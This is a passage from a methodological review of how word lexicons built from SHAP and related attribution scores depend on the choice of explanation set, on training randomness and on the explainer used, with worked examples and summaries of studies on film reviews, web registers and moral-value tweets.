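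If the model had instead learned a fixed weight of −2 for "freighter", the word would score −2 in every text that contains it, including held-out ones. Held-out texts can therefore expose a memorised combination of words, but not a memorised weight for a single word. Models can easily learn such weights by accident. If two classes are equally common, a word that is unrelated to the class and occurs in three training texts has a one in four chance of occurring in only one class. A vocabulary with thousands of rare words will contain hundreds that seem to predict the class perfectly. A list built from held-out texts omits many of these words, but only because they don't occur in those texts.

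Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, separate the data especially carefully. They study gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If several features carry nearly the same information, the one that the first tree happens to use keeps an advantage in later trees and collects most of the credit. They call this first-mover bias. In their simulations, they divide 5,000 rows into four parts:

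- 2,800 to train the models
- 800 to choose among them
- 400 to explain
- 1,000 to measure accuracy

They say they use a separate explanation set because SHAP scores on training data "would inflate attributions for features the model has memorized". Their experiments don't test this claim, because the nine methods they compare differ in how the models are trained and combined, not in which rows are explained.

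Explaining held-out rows also doesn't remove first-mover bias, since a model that favours one of several similar features does so on new rows too. When the features were highly correlated, importance rankings computed only from held-out rows had an average correlation across repeated runs of 0.958 for the best of 30 models. Averaging the scores of independently trained models raised this to about 0.977.

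### Random forests and passenger numbers

*Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* (Loecher, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that training data inflate SHAP scores. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the rows. A tree divides the rows repeatedly, each time using a test on one feature, such as whether a passenger is older than 30. A feature with many distinct values can divide the rows in more places, so it has more chances to match the outcomes by accident.

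Loecher simulated 120 rows with five features. One was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When no feature was related to the outcome, the features with many values received higher mean absolute SHAP scores than the one with two. In a second simulation, the two-category feature raised the probability of the outcome from 35% to 65%. The unrelated features still received inflated scores, which distorted the ranking.

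The proposed correction compares scores from training data with scores from held-out data. Loecher splits the rows into two parts, A and B, and trains a separate forest on each. Both forests then explain the rows in B. For feature $j$, this gives an "in" score $\phi_j^{\text{in}}$ from the forest trained on B and an "out" score $\phi_j^{\text{out}}$ from the forest trained on A. A regression without a constant measures how well the two agree across rows:

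$$\phi_j^{\text{out}}=\beta_j\,\phi_j^{\text{in}}+u,\qquad \tilde\phi_j=\beta_j\,\phi_j^{\text{in}}.$$

Here $u$ is the part of the "out" score that the "in" score does not predict, and $\tilde\phi_j$ is the corrected score. If a feature has the same effect in both forests, $\beta_j$ is close to 1 and its scores hardly change. If the forest trained on B has only fitted chance patterns in B, the scores don't agree, $\beta_j$ is close to 0, and the correction shrinks the feature's scores towards zero. In a simulation with 240 rows and a stronger effect, the "in" scores accounted for 91% of the variation in the "out" scores for the informative feature, but at most 5% for any other feature.

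A version that takes less computation needs only one forest. Each tree's random sample leaves out some rows, called out-of-bag rows, which serve as held-out data for that tree.

Loecher also tested the correction on data about Titanic passengers. The forest predicted who survived from age, sex, ticket class and passenger number, an arbitrary label. For passenger 42, the number had the second-largest SHAP score, while ticket class was a distant fourth. After the correction, the number's score was tiny. Shuffling the passenger numbers barely changed the spread of their scores, which strongly suggests that the numbers contain no useful information.

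### Why held-out scores alone are not enough

On the Titanic data, explaining only out-of-bag rows reduced the passenger number's scores but did not solve the problem, because a SHAP score measures how far a feature moves the prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. A memorised passenger number still moves the predictions for new passengers, but in directions unrelated to whether they survived.

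Suppose a useless feature adds 0.1 for half of the new passengers and subtracts 0.1 for the other half. Its signed mean is zero, but its mean absolute score is 0.1, as if it were informative. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) had already described a way to remove such scores by multiplying each score by the true outcome before averaging. If survivors count as 1 and the others as −1, the products for a useless feature average about zero on held-out rows but not on training rows, because the forest's divisions were fitted to the training outcomes.

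The same method could be used for a lexicon built from labelled texts. With positive reviews coded as 1 and negative ones as −1, the average product of a word's Shapley value and the review's label would show whether the word tends to push held-out predictions in the right direction. A word can have a large effect on the model's predictions without making them more accurate.

Loecher's correction compares the scores without using labels, and it would also work for a neural text classifier. This would require training a second network, and each word would have to occur often enough to estimate its $\beta_j$. The correction would also shrink the scores of words that the second network happened to learn differently, even if the first had not memorised them.

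### A correction without extra splits

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, seek a similar correction without a second forest or another split. Each path through a decision tree ends in a leaf, which predicts the share of its training rows that belong to the class. If $n$ of a leaf's $N$ rows belong to the class, the prediction is $n/N$. Zhu and colleagues ask what would happen if the leaf received $m$ more rows of unknown class. The prediction could then lie anywhere in the interval

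$$\left[\frac{n}{N+m},\ \frac{n+m}{N+m}\right].$$

With two extra rows, a leaf with 600 of 1,000 rows in the class has an interval from 0.599 to 0.601. A leaf whose only row is in the class has an interval from 0.33 to 1. Features that the tree uses to isolate a few training rows therefore tend to have uncertain scores.

The structure of the tree stays fixed, and each SHAP score is a weighted sum of the leaf predictions, so the intervals for the leaves give an interval for each score. To rank features cautiously, Zhu and colleagues take the value closest to zero in each interval and average these values over the test rows. They note that this measures how stable a score is, not whether it holds for unseen data. Small leaves often cause both instability and memorisation, but a large leaf can also reflect a quirk of the training data.

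Both papers tested their methods on the same kind of simulated data, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has 2,000 rows and 50 features, five of which are informative. The table shows how often an informative feature scores higher than a useless one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Importance score | Loecher | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| SHAP on out-of-bag rows | 0.73 | 0.85 |
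| Loecher's corrected SHAP | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Cautious end of the interval | – | 0.83 |

Loecher's correction is clearly the best in his own test but the worst of these scores in the later one. Leaf size may explain much of this difference. Loecher let the trees grow until a leaf could contain a single row, while Zhu and colleagues describe choosing a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 rows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) had proved in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* that useless features can receive more credit in deep trees with small leaves, although their proof concerns an older importance score that is not based on Shapley values. With larger leaves, there would be less memorisation to correct.

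The later test also repeated the simulation only five times, compared with 100 in Loecher's, so its small differences may be due to chance. In both tests, out-of-bag rows gave modestly better rankings than ordinary SHAP. The interval method does not apply directly to BERT or RoBERTa, which have no leaves.

### Reasons to explain the training data

All these tests treat a high score for a useless feature as an error. That is correct if the scores are meant to describe the world, but Loecher himself points out that the "bias" is a true effect if the aim is to explain the model, since the forest does use the passenger number.

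Correcting the scores can make them less faithful. Suppose a passenger's sex has a SHAP score of 0.20 with $\beta=0.9$, and the passenger number has a score of 0.15 with $\beta=0.05$. The corrected scores are 0.18 and 0.0075, which no longer add up to the original 0.35. To restore local accuracy, Loecher multiplies all the corrected scores for a prediction by the same factor, here about 1.87. The final scores are 0.336 for sex and 0.014 for the number. Their total is right, but 0.136 that came from the model's use of the passenger number is now credited to sex. A reader checking whether the model had overfitted, meaning that it had learned accidents of its training data, would miss the evidence.

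Memorising can also be useful. Zheng and Jiang retrained their models without the most memorised training texts, and test accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of texts at random. Unusual training texts can evidently help a model with unusual new ones. The words that required the most memorising tended to point away from the correct label, such as words of praise in a negative review. A lexicon that left out everything memorised could therefore omit useful exceptions as well as accidental associations.

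In *PFI*, a chapter on choosing between training and test data, Dankers recommends using training data to find out how much a model relies on a feature, and test data to find out how much the feature improves predictions on unseen cases. The chapter concerns permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much the model's error grows. In one simulation, Dankers compared a well-tuned model with an overfitted one. The importance scores on test data hardly changed with overfitting, while those on training data covered a much wider range. The ranking of the four features stayed the same throughout.

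The argument for using test data is stronger for permutation importance than for Shapley values. Permutation importance depends on the correct answers, so a chance pattern that the model memorised loses its apparent value on new data. By contrast, the passenger number kept some of its SHAP credit on out-of-bag rows.

Pierzyna, Basu and Saathof (2025), in *OTCliM*, chose training data for a different reason. They used weather data to predict how strongly turbulence in the air distorts light at 17 stations in New York State, and computed mean absolute SHAP scores to check whether their models had learned physically sensible relationships. SHAP explains a model's prediction, not the true value, so they argued that the scores are informative about the physics only if predictions closely match the true values. The match is usually closer on training data.

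This argument is weak on its own, because memorising also brings predictions closer to the true values. A model that had memorised every measurement would fit the training data perfectly, but we would learn nothing about turbulence from it. Their other reason is more convincing. The final model is often trained on all the available data, so no held-out data remain to explain. For text, one can instead divide the collection into ten parts, train ten models on nine parts each, and explain each model's predictions on the part left out of its training. The resulting lexicon covers every text but describes an average of ten models, none of which is the final one.

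Training sets are also usually larger, so they contain more rare words, which are often missing from the test set. One version of SST-2 has 53,879 training texts and 13,470 test texts. A typical word therefore occurs four times as often in the training texts, which halves the standard error of its average score if its scores vary equally in both sets. This advantage disappears when the sets are the same size, as in the standard IMDb collection, with 25,000 reviews in each.

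### Held-out texts from the same source

A held-out set usually comes from the same source as the training set, often by random division, so it has the same topics, authors and formatting. For example, a lexicon built from the held-out newsgroup messages would have given the header word "Posting" a high score, and a comparison with the training messages would not have revealed the problem. Held-out texts can show that a pattern extends beyond the training texts, but texts from elsewhere are needed to show that it extends beyond the source.

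Explanations can become less reliable on texts from sources other than the training data. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) tested explanations of single texts by removing the highest-ranked words, or keeping only those. The explanations were more faithful on test sets from the same source as the training data than on texts from other sources, except for Yelp. However, *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) warns that these tests can mislead on texts from other sources, and recommends comparing every result with that of a random ranking. A model may react strongly when any word is removed from an unfamiliar text.

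A related problem occurs with tabular data. Olsen (2023), in *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations*, trained a model on 1,000 simulated rows and estimated Shapley values for 250 new ones, for which the true values were known. Every estimation method made its largest errors on rows far from the centre of the training data. The methods had to learn which feature values occur together from training data that contained few unusual rows. Most methods still identified the influential features. Methods that replace hidden words with a mask token don't estimate which words occur together, so they don't make this particular error.

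### Background data are a separate choice

Background data are the cases that supply values for missing features when a method computes scores for the explanation set. Caraker and colleagues, for example, use a random sample of 100 rows. Changing the background data changes the scores even if the model and the explanation set stay the same.

The effect is easy to see in a linear model with independent features. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, give the Shapley value of feature $i$ in such a model as

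$$\phi_i=a_i(x_i-\mu_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the feature's weight, $x_i$ is its value in the row being explained, and $\mu_i$ is its average in the background data. With a weight of 2 and a value of 5, the score is 4 if the background average is 3, and 0 if it is 5. A researcher who explained training rows against a training background and test rows against a test background could therefore mistake a change in the background for a sign of memorising. Both sets need the same background.

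The formula also shows why studies of tabular data rarely report a signed mean. If the explanation set is also the background set, the values of $x_i-\mu_i$ average to zero, so every feature's signed mean is exactly zero. This does not happen in a typical lexicon, because its method replaces hidden words with a mask token or an ellipsis instead of background data, and averages only over texts that contain the word. The corresponding precaution for text is to use the same mask and the same rule for hiding words in both the training and held-out sets.

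### SHAP on both halves of SST-2 and IMDb

In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed SHAP scores for three models on samples of training and test texts from two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDb. For pairs of texts with the same label, they measured the cosine similarity of the SHAP scores, which is 1 if the two lists of scores are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the average similarity and the drop in the predicted class's probability when they masked the five highest-ranked tokens.

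| Model and reviews | Similarity, training | Similarity, test | Drop, training | Drop, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.135 | 0.110 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| BERT, IMDb | 0.180 | 0.149 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| RoBERTa, IMDb | 0.220 | 0.189 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| DistilBERT, IMDb | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

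The scores were more similar on training texts than on test texts in five of the six comparisons, and less similar for RoBERTa on SST-2. This may mean that models apply learned patterns more consistently to texts they have seen, but it doesn't show that memorised words receive higher scores. Memorising unusual sentences could equally make explanations less similar, because each sentence would have its own exceptions. The drops in probability didn't differ consistently between training and test texts.

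The measurements are also too rough to settle the question. Masking the five tokens ranked most important lowered the probability by at most 2.5 percentage points, which suggests that the rankings were poor or that the models were insensitive to the masking. Sakib and colleagues allowed only 100 model evaluations per text, and in the experiments with restaurant reviews, Kernel SHAP gave very inconsistent rankings even with 200. The definition of similarity also doesn't specify how to match the words of two different reviews. If it compares tokens by position, it doesn't measure whether the same word gets similar scores in both.

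Sakib and colleagues did not build a word list. A direct test would average each word's scores separately over training and held-out samples of equal size, using the same model and masking rule for both. It would then check whether the words whose averages differ are the ones that occur in heavily memorised texts.

### Comparing the scores from two sets

Mougan and colleagues developed a general way to compare explanations across two sets of data. They define explanation shift as a difference between the two sets' distributions of SHAP scores. To detect it, they compute scores for a reference set and a new set, then train a second, simple classifier to predict which set a row came from, using the row's scores. If this classifier does no better than chance, the original model uses its features in much the same way in both sets. They use validation data rather than training data as the reference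 set, so that they don't mistake the effects of memorising training data for changes in the new data.

Comparing SHAP scores between datasets can reveal differences that simpler checks miss. In one simulation, a model learned to predict the product of two features. In the new data, the two features had become slightly correlated, though each kept its original distribution. Separate tests of the features found no difference, but tests of their SHAP scores found an overwhelming one. Something similar could happen in text if "not" and "good" appeared together more often but each word's total count stayed the same. The scores for "good" would then change, and word counts would not reveal the difference.

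Looking only at predictions can also be misleading. If two rows get different predictions, local accuracy means their scores must differ somewhere. But rows with different scores can still get the same prediction, as both Mougan and colleagues and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) show with a model that adds two features. One feature initially ranges from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2, and the new data swaps these ranges. The predictions have the same distribution as before, but each feature's share of them has changed.

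Mougan and colleagues trained a model on Californians surveyed in 2014 to predict whether a person's journey to work takes more than 20 minutes. They then measured how its explanations shifted for people surveyed in 2018. The shift was smallest for California and largest for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. The method works without correct answers for the new data, so it cannot show whether the model has become less accurate. They leave its use on text as an open question.

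One obstacle in text is that most words are absent from most documents. A classifier that received one score per vocabulary word could recognise the set simply from which words occur, even if the model used every word in the same way. Comparing a word's scores only in texts that contain it avoids this. If the scores have standard deviation $s$ in both sets and the word occurs in $n_1$ and $n_2$ texts, the standard error of the difference between its two means is

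$$\text{SE}=s\sqrt{\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}}.$$

Suppose "Tuesday" averages 0.25 in 40 training texts and 0.02 in ten held-out texts, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each set. The difference of 0.23 is about 2.2 standard errors. It may reflect memorising, but among 1,000 words with no real difference, about 30 would differ by at least that much by chance. Comparing two random halves of the held-out set shows how many such differences to expect, and a fresh sample of texts can confirm whether the words that stood out still differ.

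### Choosing the texts

The right explanation set depends on what the lexicon is for.

| Question | Texts to explain |
|---|---|
| Which words does the model rely on in the texts it learned from, including memorised ones? | Training texts |
| Which words move its predictions on new texts of the same kind? | Held-out texts from the same source |
| Which words make those predictions more accurate? | Labelled held-out texts, with each score multiplied by the true outcome |
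| Has the model memorised some of its training texts? | Training and held-out texts, scored separately with the same masking |
| Does it use words in the same way elsewhere? | Held-out texts from both sources |

To test how well the lexicon classifies texts, researchers need texts that weren't used to compute its scores. Averaging over training and held-out texts together gives the largest vocabulary, but it hides differences between the two sets that could reveal memorising. The lists from the recommendation letters have this problem, which is serious for classifiers that were barely better than guessing. Publishing separate training and held-out averages for each word, with the number of texts behind each, would keep the full vocabulary and show readers which words scored high only in letters used to train the model.

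## Retrained models and other explainers: whether the same words return

A lexicon usually comes from one trained model and one explanation method. The starting values of a network's final layers and the order of the training texts vary randomly between training runs, so two runs can produce models that classify almost every test text alike but yield different word rankings. Changing the explanation method can also reorder the words for the same model.

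### Same predictions, different rankings

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both twice on each of four datasets, changing only the random starting values. For texts that both versions classified alike, they compared the quarter of the tokens with the highest scores. Their measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one:

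$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

In an 80-token text, each list has 20 tokens. If the lists share 16 of them, the similarity is 16/24, or 67%. Two random lists would score about 14%.

The average was 65% for Kernel SHAP and 56% for Integrated Gradients, so about one top token in five changed for SHAP and more than one in four for Integrated Gradients. The researchers then compared each trained model with a copy whose final layers had random values. Similarity fell to 29% for SHAP but only to 50% for Integrated Gradients. Much of the Integrated Gradients ranking therefore came from something other than training on the task, probably the encoder, the large pre-trained part of the network that both models shared. These Integrated Gradients scores were unsigned, so the result may not carry over to signed lexicons.

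Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy in text is one cause of the changing ranks. Suppose "superb" and "wonderful" always occur together in the test reviews. One model outputs 1 whenever a text contains "superb", and the other whenever it contains "wonderful". The models make the same prediction for every test review, but "superb" has a Shapley value of 1 and "wonderful" 0 for the first model, and the reverse for the second. Both explanations are correct, because the Shapley formula also uses partial versions of each review, and the models' outputs differ on versions that contain only one of the two words.

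Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs, so two models that gave the same output for every full and partial text would have identical Shapley values. If two models' estimated values differ, either the models respond differently to some of these texts or the estimates contain errors.

### Sentences instead of words

In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) tried to make explanations more repeatable by scoring whole sentences. They trained pairs of models on IMDb reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles labelled promotional or neutral. The two models in each pair gave the same answer for at least 96% of the reviews and Wikipedia articles, and for 80% to 91% of the abstracts.

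With SHAP, the top quarter of sentences was more similar between the two versions than the top quarter of tokens, by 5 to 22 percentage points for reviews and 9 to 17 for abstracts. For Wikipedia articles, the top sentences were less similar than the top tokens, by 4 to 25 points. The number of sentences may explain part of this difference. Wikipedia articles have 117 sentences on average and reviews have ten, so a review's top quarter is two or three sentences, which can easily match between two models.

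In 10 of 12 cases, sentence-level explanations were also less similar than token-level ones when the researchers compared a trained model with one whose final layers were random. They hoped for this, because an explanation should change when the model loses what it learned. With Integrated Gradients, however, sentences usually did worse than tokens on this second test.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) also explained the same model ten times, to separate variation caused by SHAP's random sampling from differences between trained models. For IMDb reviews, the similarity between runs was 62 to 67 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens. Similarity cannot exceed 100%, so for tokens it was at most 38% in at least half of the reviews. Someone building a word list who saw changes this large after retraining could easily attribute them to the new model when they came from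 errors in the SHAP estimates.

Most of the gain came from having fewer items to score. Ten sentences have only 1,024 subsets, so the SHAP setting, which allowed for 2,068, was enough to cover them all. When the researchers scored tokens first and then added up the scores in each sentence, the gain for reviews disappeared.

Sentence scores cannot replace word scores in a lexicon, because most sentences occur only once and there is nothing to average. They may still help someone reading a single explanation. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues asked people to classify texts with the top-scoring 10% highlighted. On IMDb reviews, accuracy was 87% without highlights, 80% with highlighted words and 84% with highlighted sentences. On Wikipedia articles, it was 62%, 61% and 65%. The differences between words and sentences were not statistically significant at the study's corrected threshold.

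### A hundred classifiers for web texts

Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2022, *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*) trained a classifier 100 times to build word lists that do not depend on a single training run. They used XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R) to sort English web texts into eight registers (kinds of text such as news stories, how-to pages and song lyrics). A text could belong to more than one register.

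In each run, they randomly assigned two-thirds of the 38,760 texts to training and one-third to validation. They trained a new copy of the model, then used Integrated Gradients, not Shapley values, to explain its correct predictions on the validation texts. They took the 20 highest-scoring words from each text and averaged each word's scores for each register. They kept a word only if it was selected in at least 70% of the runs and occurred in at least five texts.

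Without this filter, the top ten words for informational description included "lollies", "verdant", "forebears" and "gerald". Their average scores were between 0.79 and 0.93, but nine of the ten came from a single run and the tenth from three. The first stable word, "abstract", ranked 45th with a score of 0.56, although 98% of the runs selected it. To collect 100 stable words for a register, the researchers had to go down to rank 22,940 on average.

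Some words fail the filter because they are rare. The chance that at least one of a word's texts falls in the validation third is 33% if the word occurs in one text, 55% for two and 86% for five. A word found in one or two texts therefore has little chance of reaching 70%, however consistently the models use it. But rarity alone doesn't explain why only one run selected "lollies", since even a word from a single text should be in the validation third in about 33 of 100 runs.

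This kind of filter also needs many runs. A word with a true 60% chance of being selected will pass a 70% cutoff by luck about 38% of the time with ten runs, but less than 3% of the time with 100.

The stable lists are much easier to interpret:

| Register | Highest-ranked stable words |
|---|---|
| How-to | "how", "howto", "diy", "recipe" |
| Interactive discussion | "faq", "question", "answer", "forum" |
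| Informational description | "abstract", "storyline", "faqs", "faq" |
| Informational persuasion | "description", "isbn", "product", "book" |
| Lyrical | "lyrics", "poem", "written", "sorry" |
| Narrative | "bundesliga", "afp", "nba", "ufc" |
| Opinion | "review", "weblog", "psalm", "feminist" |

No word passed the filter for the eighth register, spoken texts. The classifier's average F1 for this register was only 26%, and it varied widely between runs, probably because the collection has few such texts.

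Some stable words seem to reflect quirks of the collection. "Monday", "Tuesday", "Wednesday" and "Thursday" are among the top 15 words for opinion, each selected in at least 97% of the runs. They may come from the date lines of blog posts. "Lyricsmode", apparently the name of a website, is on the lyrical list. Every run drew its texts from the same collection, so a pattern found throughout the collection returns each time. Repeated training would also have kept the header word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier.

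### How good were the stable words?

Rönnqvist and colleagues compared their lists with stability-filtered lists from a support vector machine trained on the same splits, and with TF-IDF lists made without a classifier. They measured the share of each list's words that was unique to one register, and the share that occurred in an average text of that register. The last column is calculated from the figures they report.

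| Source of the top 100 words | Unique to one register | Found in a text of the register | Found in a text outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, stable words | 82.6% | 10.1% | 5.6% |
| Support vector machine | 91.4% | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| TF-IDF | 29.9% | 10.4% | 5.8% |

The XLM-R list separates texts in a register from those outside it slightly better than the other lists. But the researchers chose its settings using the same measures they used to compare the lists, which gave it an advantage. As further evidence for the list, they report that it has more proper nouns and fewer function words, and that its words are closer in meaning. Specialists in keyword analysis generally regard a preference for content words as a strength.

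None of these measures tests faithfulness. The researchers did not delete the stable words and check whether XLM-R's predictions changed, so the evaluation is better evidence that the lists describe web registers than that they describe XLM-R.

### Why some classes have stable explanations

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 models for each of several tasks and kept those with similar accuracy. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the words. LRP uses no random sampling, so differences between explanations come from the models. The researchers measured stability by correlating each model's word scores for a text with the average scores of the other models.

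In the simplest task, every sentence had ten words. One class contained "John" and the other "James", and all the models were perfectly accurate. Their explanations agreed almost completely. Shuffling the words of each sentence before training lowered the agreement slightly.

When the researchers replaced "James" with a random word, the models still classified every sentence correctly, but the correlation for that class fell to around 0.7. The only remaining clue was the absence of "John", and an explanation cannot score an absent word. The same problem probably affects word lists for classes such as "non-abusive", which a model may recognise mainly by the lack of insults. These lists can change each time the model is retrained, even if its predictions stay the same.

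Explanations were also more stable for abstracts in astrophysics and number theory than for French news and opinion articles. Loncour and colleagues think this is probably because the two fields have more distinctive vocabularies. But the articles were longer and required a French model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary.

### Seven explainers for one model

In *The Quarrel of Local Post-hoc Explainers for Moral Values Classification*, Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) compared different explainers on the same model, rather than the same explainer on retrained models. They trained BERT to recognise moral values such as care, fairness and loyalty in tweets, using one model for each of seven topics and another for all the tweets. They then explained each model's predictions on its test tweets with seven methods, including SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients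 and LRP.

For each method, they merged the forms of each word and combined each word's scores in four ways: the sum, the average, and the same two with signs dropped. They called the results global impact scores and measured their correlation between each pair of methods.

The averaged scores from most pairs of explainers had little or no correlation. SHAP and LIME were uncorrelated, although both work by changing the input and recording the output. LRP and two simple gradient methods agreed moderately to strongly, but this is only weak evidence that they are right, because they rely on similar calculations.

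With sums, the correlations were high, but Agiollo and colleagues attribute this to word frequency. An invented example with three words shows the effect.

| Word | Occurrences | Average, method A | Average, method B | Sum, A | Sum, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 50 | 100 |
| "people" | 100 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 2 | 30 |
| "betrayal" | 10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.1 |

The averages have a correlation of −0.51, and the sums 0.94. Both methods rank "the" first by sum because it is common, which hides their disagreement about the other two words.

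The low correlations between averages may make the methods seem to disagree more than they do. Each topic had only about 1,300 to 1,700 test tweets, so many words must have occurred only once or twice, and the paper mentions no minimum number of occurrences. Random errors in those words' scores would lower the correlation even if the methods agreed about common words. But Geng and colleagues' masking and SHAP lexicons for the same model also agreed only weakly, so the disagreement is probably not just due to these particular tweets.

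Agiollo and colleagues also found no positive correlation between any method's scores and two dictionaries of moral words. They conclude that the explainers probably misrepresent BERT. They mention that BERT may instead have relied on words specific to each topic, but consider this unlikely.

A follow-up paper, *From large language models to small logic programs* (Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2024), found the same disagreement for easy tasks such as recognising spam. To compare the lists with BERT's own predictions, the researchers took the top words from each explainer and trained a decision tree to imitate BERT using only the presence or absence of those words and their combinations.

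For YouTube comments, with 150 words per class, the tree agreed with BERT on 94.0% of texts when the words came from LIME and 80.8% when they came from SHAP. For tweets about protests in Baltimore, with 50 words per class, agreement was 95.7% with SHAP's words and 95.3% with LIME's, so the better explainer depended on the task. The test shows which words are useful for predicting BERT's answers, but a word can help predict them without affecting BERT if it often occurs beside a word that does.

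### Explainers and human marks of gender stereotypes

*Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations* (Jeyaraj and Delany, 2025) found much better agreement between SHAP and LIME. The study trained BERT to recognise gender stereotypes in short statements and explained its correct predictions with SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and attention weights. For each text, it compared the sets of words that each method scored above a threshold. The Jaccard similarity was 65% between SHAP and LIME, and between 93% and 96% for every pair among LIME, Integrated Gradients and attention weights.

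These figures are less impressive than they look, because long lists overlap by chance. If a text has ten eligible words and two methods each pick nine at random, their average Jaccard similarity is 82%. If they pick five each, it is 35%. Jeyaraj and Delany removed function words beforehand, and LIME selected fewer words than the other methods. The other three may agree so closely partly because they selected most of the remaining words. Jaccard similarity also ignores the order and size of the scores, unlike the correlations in the moral-values study.

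LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all explain one prediction at a time. The paper's suggestion that LIME differs because it is a local method therefore cannot be right.

Three people marked the words that made each statement a stereotype. The table gives the Jaccard similarity of each method's words to the words that at least two people marked, and to the words that all three marked.

| Method | At least two people | All three people |
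|---|---|---|
| LIME | 32.4% | 23.9% |
| SHAP | 37.6% | 11.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 36.5% | 26.2% |
| Attention | 37.9% | 17.3% |

The ranking depends on the standard used, with SHAP dropping from second place to last. When all three people marked the same word, it was usually "woman", "men" or "man", whereas more than 95% of the words each explainer selected were not explicitly about gender. The best combination of methods reached 38.2% similarity with the words that at least two people marked, barely more than attention alone.

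The task affected similarity to the words people marked more than the explainer did. For hate speech, the similarity between SHAP's words and the human marks was 65%, probably because slurs are obvious to people and useful to the model. For film reviews, no method exceeded 12%. A lexicon that looks convincing for hate speech is therefore no evidence that the same explainer will produce a convincing one for sentiment.

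### One model or a family of models

Whether to filter a lexicon for stability depends on what it is meant to describe. Let $m_w^{(r)}$ be the average score of word $w$ in the model from training run $r$. It has three parts:

$$m_w^{(r)}=\mu_w+\delta_w^{(r)}+\varepsilon_w^{(r)}.$$

Here $\mu_w$ is the word's average effect over all possible trainings, $\delta_w^{(r)}$ is this model's deviation from that average, and $\varepsilon_w^{(r)}$ is the error from explaining a limited number of texts with an imperfect estimate. Averaging over many trainings shrinks both $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$, leaving $\mu$. Knowing $\mu$ is useful to a linguist studying web registers, or to a company that retrains its classifier every month and wants to know which words the next version is likely to use.

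Someone checking a model already in use needs that model's own score, $\mu+\delta$. Suppose a moderation model gives "clinic" a score of 0.5 towards "abusive", while nine retrained copies give it 0. The average across all ten is 0.05, and a 70% stability filter would remove the word because it appears in only one run. Yet the model in use may be flagging people who ask for directions to a clinic.

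The auditor still has to rule out an estimation error. Explaining the same model again, with new random subsets and new texts that contain "clinic", reduces $\varepsilon$ without changing $\delta$. If the score stays near 0.5, the nine other models are no reason to dismiss it. The auditor could also test the effect without SHAP by replacing "clinic" in real messages and checking whether the filter's output changes.

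The two aims coincide if the retrained models' outputs are averaged to make each prediction. A word's Shapley value for the averaged output equals the average of its Shapley values for the individual models, because the formula only adds and subtracts outputs. If a company runs ten copies of a classifier and averages their outputs, the averaged scores describe the system it uses, and "clinic" has a score of 0.05 in that system. The same holds for the averaged tree models that Caraker and colleagues studied, but only if the whole group makes the predictions.

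## Film reviews and question pairs: testing a word's score as a general rule

Even if every retrained model and every explainer gave a word the same average, that average might not match the word's score in any text. Suppose a word has a Shapley value of 0.8 in six texts and −0.4 in four. Its signed mean is (4.8 − 1.6)/10 = 0.32, because the negative scores cancel a third of the positive total. This is not close to either score. Its mean absolute score is (4.8 + 1.6)/10 = 0.64. A reader who sees 0.32 in a lexicon will conclude that the word pushes predictions up, although it pushes them down in four of the ten texts.

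Explaining more texts would not make the claim more reliable. With 1,000 texts in the same proportions, the standard error of the mean falls to about 0.02, but the claim still fails in 40% of the texts.

Printing both means shows whether a word's scores cancel, because the means differ in size only when some scores are positive and others negative. It doesn't show how often each sign occurs. A word that scores 0.6 in eight texts and −0.8 in two has the same signed mean (0.32) and mean absolute score (0.64) as the earlier example, and almost the same standard deviation (0.56 against 0.59), but it pushes predictions down half as often. A lexicon therefore needs a more direct measure of spread beside each mean, such as the share of positive scores or a range that contains most of the scores.

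### From a claim to a rule

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) developed ExSum (short for "explanation summary"), a framework for checking claims of this kind. It turns a claim into a rule that specifies which words it covers and what range of scores it predicts for them.

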